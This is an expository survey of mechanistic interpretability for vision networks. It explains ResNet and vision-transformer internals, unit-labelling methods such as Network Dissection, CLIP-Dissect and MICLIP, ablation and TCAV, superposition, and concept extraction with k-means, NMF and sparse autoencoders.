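# Whether human-interpretable abstractions can be recovered from the mechanisms of vision networks

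## The question and the parts of a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, usually a score for every class on a fixed list (school bus, zebra, teapot). Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores are right on a large set of labelled photographs, so any rules the network follows are in the weights rather than written by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain what each part of such a network computes and how the parts affect one another.

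Anyone with a vision network's file can read every weight, put a photograph of a bus through the network and record every intermediate number used to compute the score. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) grants that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts, but argues that vectors and weight tensors give a person no understanding of why the network classified the photograph as a bus. The paper compares a network to the weather or an economy, which scientists make sense of by grouping a huge number of small interacting variables into fewer, larger ones. A network is easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can measure and change each small variable exactly.

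For a vision network, the obvious candidates for the larger variables are concepts, which are categories that a person can recognise and name, such as wheel, window or stripes. A description in terms of concepts is an abstraction because it deliberately leaves out most of the mechanism. Whether anyone can recover such a description from the mechanism is a separate question from whether the recovered description is true of the mechanism.

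### From pixels to a score

Most vision networks have a long backbone, which turns the image into a set of numbers, and a short classifier head, which turns those numbers into scores. Any representation of something like a wheel forms in the backbone, but explanation research has concentrated on the backbone's output and on the head. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that work on the backbone itself is at an early stage and mostly concerns its top layers.

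One example of a vision network is the 34-layer ResNet from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The image enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of 147 weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each colour value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image, moving the filter two pixels at a time, and produces a grid of 112 by 112 numbers that are high where the image matches the filter. A step called ReLU, max(0, x), then sets the negative numbers to zero, which gives the filter's activation map. A filter and its map together make a channel, or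 *unit*. The unit's activation is the whole map or, at one place in the image, a single number.

Later layers apply the same operation to the previous layer's maps instead of to colours. A unit is roughly a weighted sum of earlier units plus a constant, cut off at zero. (ResNets also rescale each sum before the cut-off, but after training one can fold the rescaling into the weights.) The maps shrink from 56 by 56 cells to 28, 14 and finally 7 on a side, while the number of units per layer rises from 64 to 512. A filter in the last stage covers 3 by 3 cells of 512 maps, so each unit there has 4,608 weights.

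At the end, the network averages each of the last 512 maps down to one number. The score for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "school bus" or "zebra", is a weighted sum of these 512 numbers, with different weights for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

After every two layers, a shortcut connection adds the layers' input to their output. If the input is x and the two layers compute F(x), the result is F(x) + x, which then passes through another ReLU. Kaiming He and colleagues added the shortcuts because very deep networks trained badly without them. The 34-layer network misclassified 28.5% of ImageNet's validation images without shortcuts and 25.0% with them. The shortcuts complicate tracing causes, because a unit many layers back can contribute to a late unit's activation by a route that skips the layers in between.

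### Patches, heads and the residual stream

The vision transformer replaces this stack of sliding filters with a transformer, a design from language processing. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) gave the transformer patches of an image in place of words. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels yields 196 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest of their three sizes, with 86 million parameters. The network then adds a position embedding to each vector, which is a learned vector for the patch's place in the grid. The sequence also includes a vector that belongs to no patch, called the class token, and the classifier head computes the scores from this token's final state alone.

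Twelve layers follow, each made of an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between positions using twelve attention heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then does the following for each position *i*.

1. It takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of every position *j*, and divides by √64.
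2. Softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to one.
3. The head adds up the values of all positions in those proportions.

A final matrix maps the results of the twelve heads back to 768 numbers. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 units, applies a smooth variant of ReLU to each, and maps them back to 768 numbers. These 3,072 units are a transformer's closest equivalent to the units of a ResNet.

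Each attention and MLP block adds its output to the vector it started from, so at any depth the vector at a position is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wrote about language models, but the vision transformer has the same additive structure. The stream itself does no computation. Attention heads and MLP blocks "read" from it through one linear map and "write" to it through another.

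The axes of the stream are arbitrary. Rotating all 768 of them, and rotating every matrix that touches them to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, given some adjustments for the normalisation steps. There is therefore no obvious reason for coordinate 412, say, to stand for anything. This is one reason researchers speak of *features*. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, or equivalently a weighted combination of its units, and a single unit is the special case of a direction along one axis. In a ResNet, the axes of the stream are less arbitrary because the ReLU acts on each one separately.

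The two designs also differ in what a person can read off the weights. A convolutional filter has a fixed layout, so a person can see "wheels below, windows above" in it as an arrangement of positive weights. A transformer connects positions through attention weights, which it computes anew for each image. These connections need not be local. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others attend to nearby patches.

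### A unit with a complete formula

Suppose that a unit in a convolutional network has just three inputs from the layer below. One responds to wheels (*w*), one to windows (*g*, for glass) and one to stripes (*s*), each with an activation between 0 and 1, and the unit computes

u = max(0, 0.9w + 0.7g − 0.8s − 0.5).

The example is invented, but it resembles a real one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom.

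The formula fully describes the mechanism, since it gives the right value of u for any input. But it contains neither the concept of a car nor a reason why stripes count against one. The training set may have had many zebras near jeeps, but the formula would look the same if the reason were different. The example also assumes that the three inputs respond to wheels, windows and stripes, which someone would first have to establish in a real network.

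With every input either fully on or fully off there are eight cases:

| Present in the image | u |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| wheels | 0.4 |
| windows | 0.2 |
| stripes | 0 |
| wheels and windows | 1.1 |
| wheels and stripes | 0 |
| windows and stripes | 0 |
| wheels, windows and stripes | 0.3 |

Wheels alone give a response of 0.4, and windows alone give 0.2. Wheels with windows and stripes give 0.3, which is less than wheels alone. The label "fires for wheels with windows" is therefore wrong, although it is easy to read and someone who looked only at the images with the strongest response would probably choose it.

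If only activations above 0.5 count as firing, the gloss needs just one amendment, "and no stripes", to be right in all eight cases. But the units in the next layer apply no such threshold. They add the 0.4 into their sums along with the 1.1, so a description that treats 0.4 as zero will go wrong in later layers. Ordinary photographs may not reveal the error. Wheels nearly always appear with windows in pictures of traffic, so the gloss could hold for thousands of test images before one showed a wheel without windows.

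### Readable, faithful, simple

Geiger and colleagues describe the aim of the field as intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of what happens in the network. Such a description must meet three requirements. It needs *readability*, which means that a person can understand and use it. It also needs *faithfulness*, which means that it is true of the mechanism, either in the outputs it predicts or in the internal steps as well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, defines explanatory faithfulness as how well an explanation fits a model and argues that the notion is well-defined. Finally, the description must be simpler than the mechanism, since otherwise there is no reason to use it instead. The toy unit shows that any two of these requirements can hold without the third.

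"Fires for wheels with windows" is readable and simple but not faithful.

Replacing the three inputs with a single variable, p = 0.9w + 0.7g − 0.8s, gives a description that is faithful and simple but not readable. The unit's output depends only on p. It fires when p exceeds 0.5, by the amount of the excess. But p equals 0.1 both for a striped wheel and for a very faint wheel with no stripes, and nobody has a word for what those have in common. Real networks contain units with a similar defect. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call units that respond to several unrelated things *polysemantic*. A network cut down to a small working core might be full of them.

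The table is readable and, for on-or-off inputs, perfectly faithful, but it isn't simpler than the formula. It has eight rows, while the formula has one line, and each further input doubles the number of rows. A late unit in the 34-layer ResNet, with its 4,608 weights, would need 2 to the power of 4,608 rows. Any single row would still be a plain sentence, but no one could understand the whole table, so at that size the lack of simplicity also makes it less readable.

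One description nearly meets all three demands for this unit. "Fires when the image contains more car parts than stripes" (counting wheels, windows and stripes as one each) is right about firing in all eight rows, and anybody can apply it. However, it leaves out the size of the response, and it fails once the inputs take values in between. A half-visible wheel with w = 0.5 gives 0.45 − 0.5, which is below zero, so the unit does not fire even though there is more wheel than stripe. Even a good abstraction therefore holds only for some range of inputs and some aspect of the output, and a claim of faithfulness that leaves these unstated is hard to check.

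### Where researchers disagree

Olah and colleagues hold that vision networks already contain human-interpretable abstractions that we can recover. They claim that networks consist of understandable features, which weights connect into *circuits*, subgraphs of the network whose algorithms one can follow step by step. They base this on thousands of hours studying individual units, mostly in InceptionV1, and call their claims speculative. They also concede that polysemantic units seriously limit the programme.

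Geiger and colleagues worry more about "just-so" stories, accounts that sound right but have no connection to the network's internal workings. They judge a high-level description by changing one of its variables, making the matching change inside the network, and checking whether the two still agree. This test would immediately expose the flaw in the gloss on the toy unit, since an experimenter can switch off the window input without waiting for a photograph of a loose tyre.

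In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search is a mistake because large networks are complex systems, and a paragraph is unlikely to capture a model that takes up terabytes. They think researchers should start from patterns of activity across many neurons rather than from single neurons and circuits.

Some researchers build abstractions into the network instead of recovering them from a trained one. In a concept bottleneck model, for instance, the network scores the image on named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores. In *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2025) classify such models as explainable by design but caution that they are not transparent. An opaque network may still compute the concept scores, and a score labelled "wheel" may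 not track wheels.

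## When a unit can be said to detect a concept

The toy unit had detectors for wheels, windows and stripes as its inputs. For a unit in a real network, the sentence "this unit detects cats" can make any of four claims:

- *coverage*: the unit fires when a cat is present;
- *exclusivity*: it fires only when a cat is present;
- *decodability*: a person who knows the unit's activation can tell whether a cat is present;
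- *use*: later layers treat the activation as a sign of a cat, so that changing it shifts the output as adding or removing a cat would.

Each can hold while the next fails. A unit that fires on every animal covers cats without being exclusive to them. A unit that fires only on black cats is exclusive to cats, but if one cat in twenty is black, its silence carries almost no information. Someone who guessed "cat" whenever it fired would be right on 5% of the images with cats and on all the images without. The average of the two rates, known as balanced accuracy, is 52.5%, and tossing a coin gives 50%. Finally, a unit could track cats perfectly while all its outgoing weights are zero, so that a cat is decodable from it and the network makes no use of it. (Decodability does not even require coverage, since a unit that goes silent exactly when a cat appears would serve just as well.)

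### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined coverage and exclusivity in one number. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the label is a mask marking the exact pixels. They scored each unit as follows.

1. Put every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
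2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks by interpolation and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
4. For each concept with mask L, compute the intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, adding up the pixels over the whole dataset before dividing.
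5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the unit's mask and the mask for "wheel" contain 1,000 pixels each and share 100. Together they cover 1,900 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,900 = 0.053 and the unit counts as a wheel detector, even though nine tenths of the area where it fires is not wheel and it misses nine tenths of the wheel area. It would still count as a wheel detector if the masks shared only 77 pixels.

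The overlap is still much larger than chance would produce. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset has 200,000 pixels, and two unrelated masks of this size would share about five. The unit's activity is therefore related to wheels, but "detector" is a strong word for it. Bau and colleagues used the cut-off mainly to compare networks, and they report that changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

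The fixed 0.5% can also make a good unit fail. If sky filled a fifth of a dataset's pixels, a unit that fired only on sky could score at most 0.5/20 = 0.025.

A concept can also be fairly decodable from a unit with a low IoU. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied a later version of the method to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". Unit 150 had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes, but a single threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with 85.6% balanced accuracy. IoU can be low because a unit responds at an airplane's location without matching its outline, especially when the activation map is coarse.

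However, that figure doesn't show that the unit responds only to airplanes. Two of ImageNet's thousand classes are airplanes. If the unit had the same error rate on images with and without airplanes, only about one in 85 of the images that activated it in a class-balanced sample would show an airplane.

People also checked the labels from the 2017 study. Raters looked at the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and judged whether the label described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the study's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by people. Part of the gap arises because units can only receive labels from Broden, which has few words for simple patterns.

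In another experiment, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so the original units match concepts far better than random directions do. The rotation loses no information, so any concept that could be decoded from the whole layer still can be, even if no single unit matches it anymore.

### Formulas and free text

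*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the IoU score but allowed logical formulas as labels. The search starts from single concepts, extends the ten best candidates with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. In the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, covers sports grounds more broadly, including volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but not football fields.

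Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful units had odd formulas, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas interpreted this unit as a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. That may well be right, but "vertical rails" was a human guess, and the IoU measures only how well the formula matches the unit. A mean IoU of 0.099 also leaves most of the units' behaviour unexplained. If the two masks are the same size, it means that only 18% of each overlaps the other.

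The formula also depends on the search, because keeping only ten candidates at each step can discard the beginning of a better formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, calculated bounds on the IoU that an unfinished formula could still reach, which let them rule out most formulas without testing them. They found that, when concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from the earlier search were not the best available.

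Everything so far applies only to the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) instead computes the IoU over a chosen range of activations, so weaker activations can get their own labels. For the toy unit, "wheels with windows" might describe the top range and "wheels" a lower one.

Masks take a lot of work to make, and a fixed list of concepts is limiting. MILAN, the system in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), instead generates a phrase for each unit. According to *DeViL* (2023), it was trained on over 50,000 human descriptions of units, each based on the unit's 15 most activating images with everything hidden except the regions where the unit fired. The phrases are flexible but not always accurate. MILAN produced "grass" where a person wrote "green animals and plants", and "diagonal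 lines" where a person wrote "horizontal lines". *DeViL* presents a competing system and compares the two by how closely their phrases resemble the human ones. This measures agreement about the same 15 images, so a phrase could match the human wording exactly and still be false of the unit on every other image.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Oikarinen and Weng, needs neither masks nor human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors in a shared space, where a picture of a bus lies near the word "bus". The method scores every image in a collection against every word in a list, which gives each word a profile of scores across the images. It then averages the unit's activation over each image and chooses the word whose profile is most similar to these averages. Averaging discards where in the image the unit fires, so the method has trouble distinguishing an airplane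 unit from a sky unit if airplanes and sky mostly appear together.

Each unit in a classifier's final layer corresponds to a known class, so its label can be checked. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP-Dissect chose the correct label from 1,000 names for 95.6% of final-layer units in a 50-layer ResNet. Units in inner layers have no known correct labels. CLIP-Dissect also assigns a label to every unit, even those that match none well, so *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the method to vision transformers, reports how many units exceed a similarity threshold.

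### Scoring a label

Studies of unit labels have used very different scores to show that their labels are good. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of these scores by writing each as a function of two lists: the unit's activations on a set of images and the presence of the concept in the same images. It illustrates the problem with a "pet" unit that fires on the first three of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

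| Label | Firing images that contain the concept | Concept images on which the unit fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

The column of firing images measures exclusivity and reveals false positives, where the unit fires without the concept. Measuring coverage requires the column of concept images, which reveals false negatives, where the concept appears but the unit does not fire. A rater who sees only strongly activating images can judge only exclusivity, on which "pet" and "animal" score equally.

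Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. One deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds labels to random images until the number of labels doubles, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests, and they counted a score as passing if it fell for more than 90% of units. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two scores that combine exclusivity with coverage (F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve).

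The share of a unit's firing images that contain the concept did not fall for any unit when false labels were added. Yet raters estimate this share when they judge a unit's top images, as they did in the original check of Network Dissection. Plain accuracy failed both tests because most units do not fire on most images and most concepts are absent from them, which makes almost any label correct for almost every image.

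Generating new images from a label does not solve the problem. *CoSy* (2024) scores a label by comparing the unit's activation on these images with its activation on other images, and both of its scores failed the test with deleted labels. The scores are biased towards labels that are too narrow, because images generated from the word "dog" cannot show that the unit also fires on cats.

For units with a known function, such as those in a final layer, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1 against 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for the share of firing images. Oikarinen and colleagues think thresholds probably explain the lower scores, since reducing activations to on or off discards information. They treat their two tests as necessary but not sufficient. A score can pass both and rank the candidate labels correctly even if the best one describes the unit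 badly. All 18 scores compare a unit with what is in the image, so none of them measures whether the network uses the unit.

### Removing a unit

The usual test of use is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with a neutral value such as zero to see what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the damage from ablating a unit with its class selectivity, defined as

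(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean on all other classes. The value is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues tested, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it did somewhat less (the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43). They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, although they noted that they had not tested selectivity for features smaller than a class.

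*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment and looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that fires on beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. The two studies are compatible, because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

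With so many classes, the worst-hit one will show some loss by chance. The match between the damaged classes and the unit's label is more convincing evidence, because nothing in the procedure forces a unit labeled "bed" to matter for bedrooms.

Groups of units give a similar result. In the scene classifier with the airplane unit, Bau and colleagues found the four units (out of 512) whose removal most reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort". Their labels were snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four lowered balanced accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance. With only those 20 left in the layer, accuracy was still 77.7%.

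So the network relies on these units to classify ski resorts, and their labels make sense. But this doesn't show that it uses the snow unit to represent snow specifically. A unit that detects large white areas would probably produce the same loss of accuracy, and one would have to test the unit on white beaches or salt flats to tell the difference. The units that best match a concept are also not necessarily the ones that affect it most. For this reason, *GAN Dissection* (2018), which studied networks that generate images, compared two separate sets of "tree" units.

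A unit whose removal does no damage is also hard to interpret. If two units respond to beds, the network may still perform well when only one is removed, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that such redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading. The damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

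Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training instead of ablating units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their results as showing that networks can be trained to perform well without selective units. A particular network may still depend on its selective units.

### Sensitivity to a concept direction

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from a concept and looks for a corresponding direction in a layer. It can test, for example, whether stripes matter for the class "zebra".

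1. Collect images with stripes and a set of random images, and record the layer's activations for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept direction.
3. For each zebra image, compute the derivative of the zebra score along v, which is ∇h(a) · v. Here a is the vector of activations and h is the rest of the network, from this layer to the zebra score.
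4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this derivative is positive.

Repeating the procedure with other random images shows whether the score differs from what a meaningless direction would give. The classifier tests whether the concept can be decoded from the network's activations, and the derivative gives evidence about whether the network uses it.

The score doesn't distinguish a concept that suppresses a unit from one that has no effect on it. If each concept direction in the toy example is the axis of one input, the derivative for wheels is 0.9 when the unit is on and zero when it is off. The unit is on in four of the eight cases, so wheels score 0.5. The derivative for stripes is −0.8 or zero, so stripes score 0, the same as an input with no effect. The score also depends only on how often the derivative is positive, so a derivative of 0.001 would count as much as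 0.9. The derivative describes the effect of a very small change in the activations, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if the stripes disappeared. The concept direction can also reflect anything else that sets the striped images apart, including grass if the examples are mostly photographs of zebras.

### Labels that take the output into account

MICLIP is designed to give units labels that fit the network's output as well as its input. Shi and colleagues train a single linear layer to map a network's activations into CLIP's space. They train it on 100,000 ImageNet images to bring each mapped vector closer to CLIP's vectors for the image and for the class name that the network predicted. To label a unit, they pass its activation alone through this map and choose the concept with the most similar vector. In the final layer the labels were right for every unit. This result is less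 impressive given that the training data included the predicted classes, which the final layer determines directly, and that a baseline using only activation values got 99.4%.

The labels still come from correlations, and interventions only test them afterwards. For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues took the five units in a late layer that best matched the class name and set them to zero. They did the same with learned features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. Accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points, from a starting level of about 80%:

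| Method for choosing the five | ResNet-50, units | ViT-Base, units | ViT-Base, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | −2.95 | −0.37 | −4.03 |
| CLIP-Dissect | −12.31 | −0.04 | −27.78 |
| MICLIP | −17.24 | −0.04 | −32.04 |

In the ResNet, the units MICLIP found matter more to the class than those found by the older methods. The predicted classes account for much of this. A version trained only on the predicted classes did slightly more damage than the full method (−17.98), and a version trained only on the images did less (−12.63). But when Shi and colleagues tested texture concepts from outside the training set on a CLIP network, doubling the units chosen by the prediction-only version lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, when it should have raised it.

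Doubling is a useful second check because damage from removal does not show what a unit stands for. In the same CLIP network, removing the units that the activation-value baseline chose for ImageNet classes cost 23.3 points, but doubling them cost 8.1 as well. The network clearly depends on those units, yet more activation did not act as more evidence for the class. (Doubling can also push activations outside their normal range, so the check is not conclusive either.)

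In the vision transformer, removing five units from the residual stream caused a loss of at most 1.4 points, whichever method had chosen them. Removing five learned features from the same stream caused a loss of up to 32 points.

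## Neurons, directions and learned features

The gap between those two losses suggests that a single unit is often the wrong part of a network to label with a concept. This is expected in a transformer's residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary, but it can also happen in a convolutional network. Olah and colleagues followed the car detector in InceptionV1 into the next layer and found its signal spread over several units that mainly detect dogs, with no pure car detector in that layer. They call this *superposition* and suggest that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can distinguish them by the pattern across units.

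When units have several meanings, the weights between them are harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

### Three features in two units

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small networks that squeeze a list of feature strengths x into fewer units and then try to recover it. If W_i is the direction that stores feature i, and W is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the squeezed vector is h = Wx and the recovered list is

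x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of feature directions. When feature i is present at strength 1, it adds W_j · W_i to the reading for another feature j. This effect is called interference, and it is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular.

Suppose that two units have to store three features: wheels, fur and lettering. Let b be zero, and let the directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

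- wheels: (1, 0)
- fur: (−0.5, 0.87)
- lettering: (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. The readings below are in the order wheels, fur, lettering.

| Present | The two units | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| wheels and lettering | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

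The network recovers a single feature perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When two features occur together, it recovers each at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out, so the network represents them the same way as a blank wall.

This tradeoff is better when the features are rare, because they seldom appear together. If three features each appear independently at 1% of image positions, about 1% of the positions with any feature have more than one. If each appears at half of all positions, about 57% do.

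Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two units, and found that the networks stored more features when the features were rarer. With common features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so they interfere positively. The ReLU does not remove positive interference by itself, but a negative bias b can push it below zero, where the ReLU removes it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found in a similar toy model that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that most features are stored either almost fully or hardly at all. If real networks behave like this, they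 have no direction for some rare concepts.

Both units in the example are polysemantic. The first responds to all three features, and the second responds to fur and lettering with opposite signs, which is possible because the units have no ReLU of their own and can go negative. However, units can be polysemantic without superposition. If two units store two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes, both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere.

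A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A layer of 512 units could therefore store far more than 512 features with little interference. It is less certain that real networks do this, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalise.

### Clusters, parts and sparse codes

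If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions in the activations. TCAV finds a direction for a concept that someone has already chosen and illustrated with examples. Other methods start from the activations, and researchers name the directions afterwards.

ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, groups pieces of images.

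1. Take about 50 images of one class and cut each into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments), so that the pieces range from textures to whole objects.
2. Enlarge every segment to the size of a full image, put it through the network and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Group the activation vectors with k-means, which places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Discard segments that lie far from their centre.
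4. Rank the groups by their TCAV score for the class.

For police vans, the top-ranked concepts included tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. Removing the five top-ranked concepts from test images made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly. This is good evidence that those image regions matter, but weaker evidence that the network has a separate internal variable for each concept, because the experiment changed pixels and not activations.

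*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) clusters units instead of segments, grouping those that respond most strongly in the same places across many images. This covers more of the network, but two units that detect different properties of a dog's muzzle would probably end up in the same group.

K-means assigns each segment to exactly one group, so a patch that shows a wheel on asphalt counts as either wheel or asphalt. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lets a patch contain several concepts.

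1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cut crops from them.
2. Record the crops' activations in a matrix A with one row per crop, averaging over positions if the network is convolutional.
3. Find two smaller matrices with no negative entries, Z and D, that minimise ‖A − ZDᵀ‖². Each column of D is a concept direction, and each row of Z states how much of every concept one crop contains.
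4. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops that contain most of it and repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer, which splits it into sub-concepts.

The third step is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Because NMF allows no negative values, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the decision mainly to two concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants" based on crops from pictures of people shovelling snow.

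A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows far more concepts than the layer has units. For one activation vector a, it works as follows.

1. The encoder computes a list of feature strengths, z = σ(Ea + c), where E and c are learned and σ sets negative values to zero.
2. A sparsity rule keeps most of the list at zero. The TopK version keeps the K largest strengths and deletes the rest. The original version adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, to the training loss.
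3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, â = Dz, usually plus a constant vector.
4. Training adjusts E, c and D to make the reconstruction loss ‖a − â‖² small over millions of activations.

In the example with wheels, fur and lettering, an SAE with three features could learn the three directions from the activations of two units. This is why researchers hope SAEs will undo superposition.

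### One objective, different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that all these methods solve the same dictionary learning problem. Each one minimises ‖A − ZDᵀ‖², where D is the dictionary of directions and Z holds the strengths, but they place different constraints on Z and D. The comparison also includes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

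| Method | Constraint | How it describes one patch |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | each row of Z has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | as one concept |
| PCA | DᵀD = I | as a positive or negative amount of every concept |
| NMF (CRAFT) | Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0 | as a sum of concepts |
| SAE | an encoder computes Z, with at most K non-zero entries per row | as a sum of at most K concepts |

PCA can't represent superposition, since its directions are perpendicular and a layer has no more perpendicular directions than dimensions. It may also miss a concept that is present in every image, such as the head in a set of dog pictures, because such a concept adds little variation.

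On the last layer of a ResNet-50, PCA had the lowest reconstruction error (0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means). But it used every concept for every image, while 44% of the concept strengths from NMF and 95% of those from k-means were zero. When Fel and colleagues extracted directions from different subsets of the images, PCA's changed most (its instability score was 0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means).

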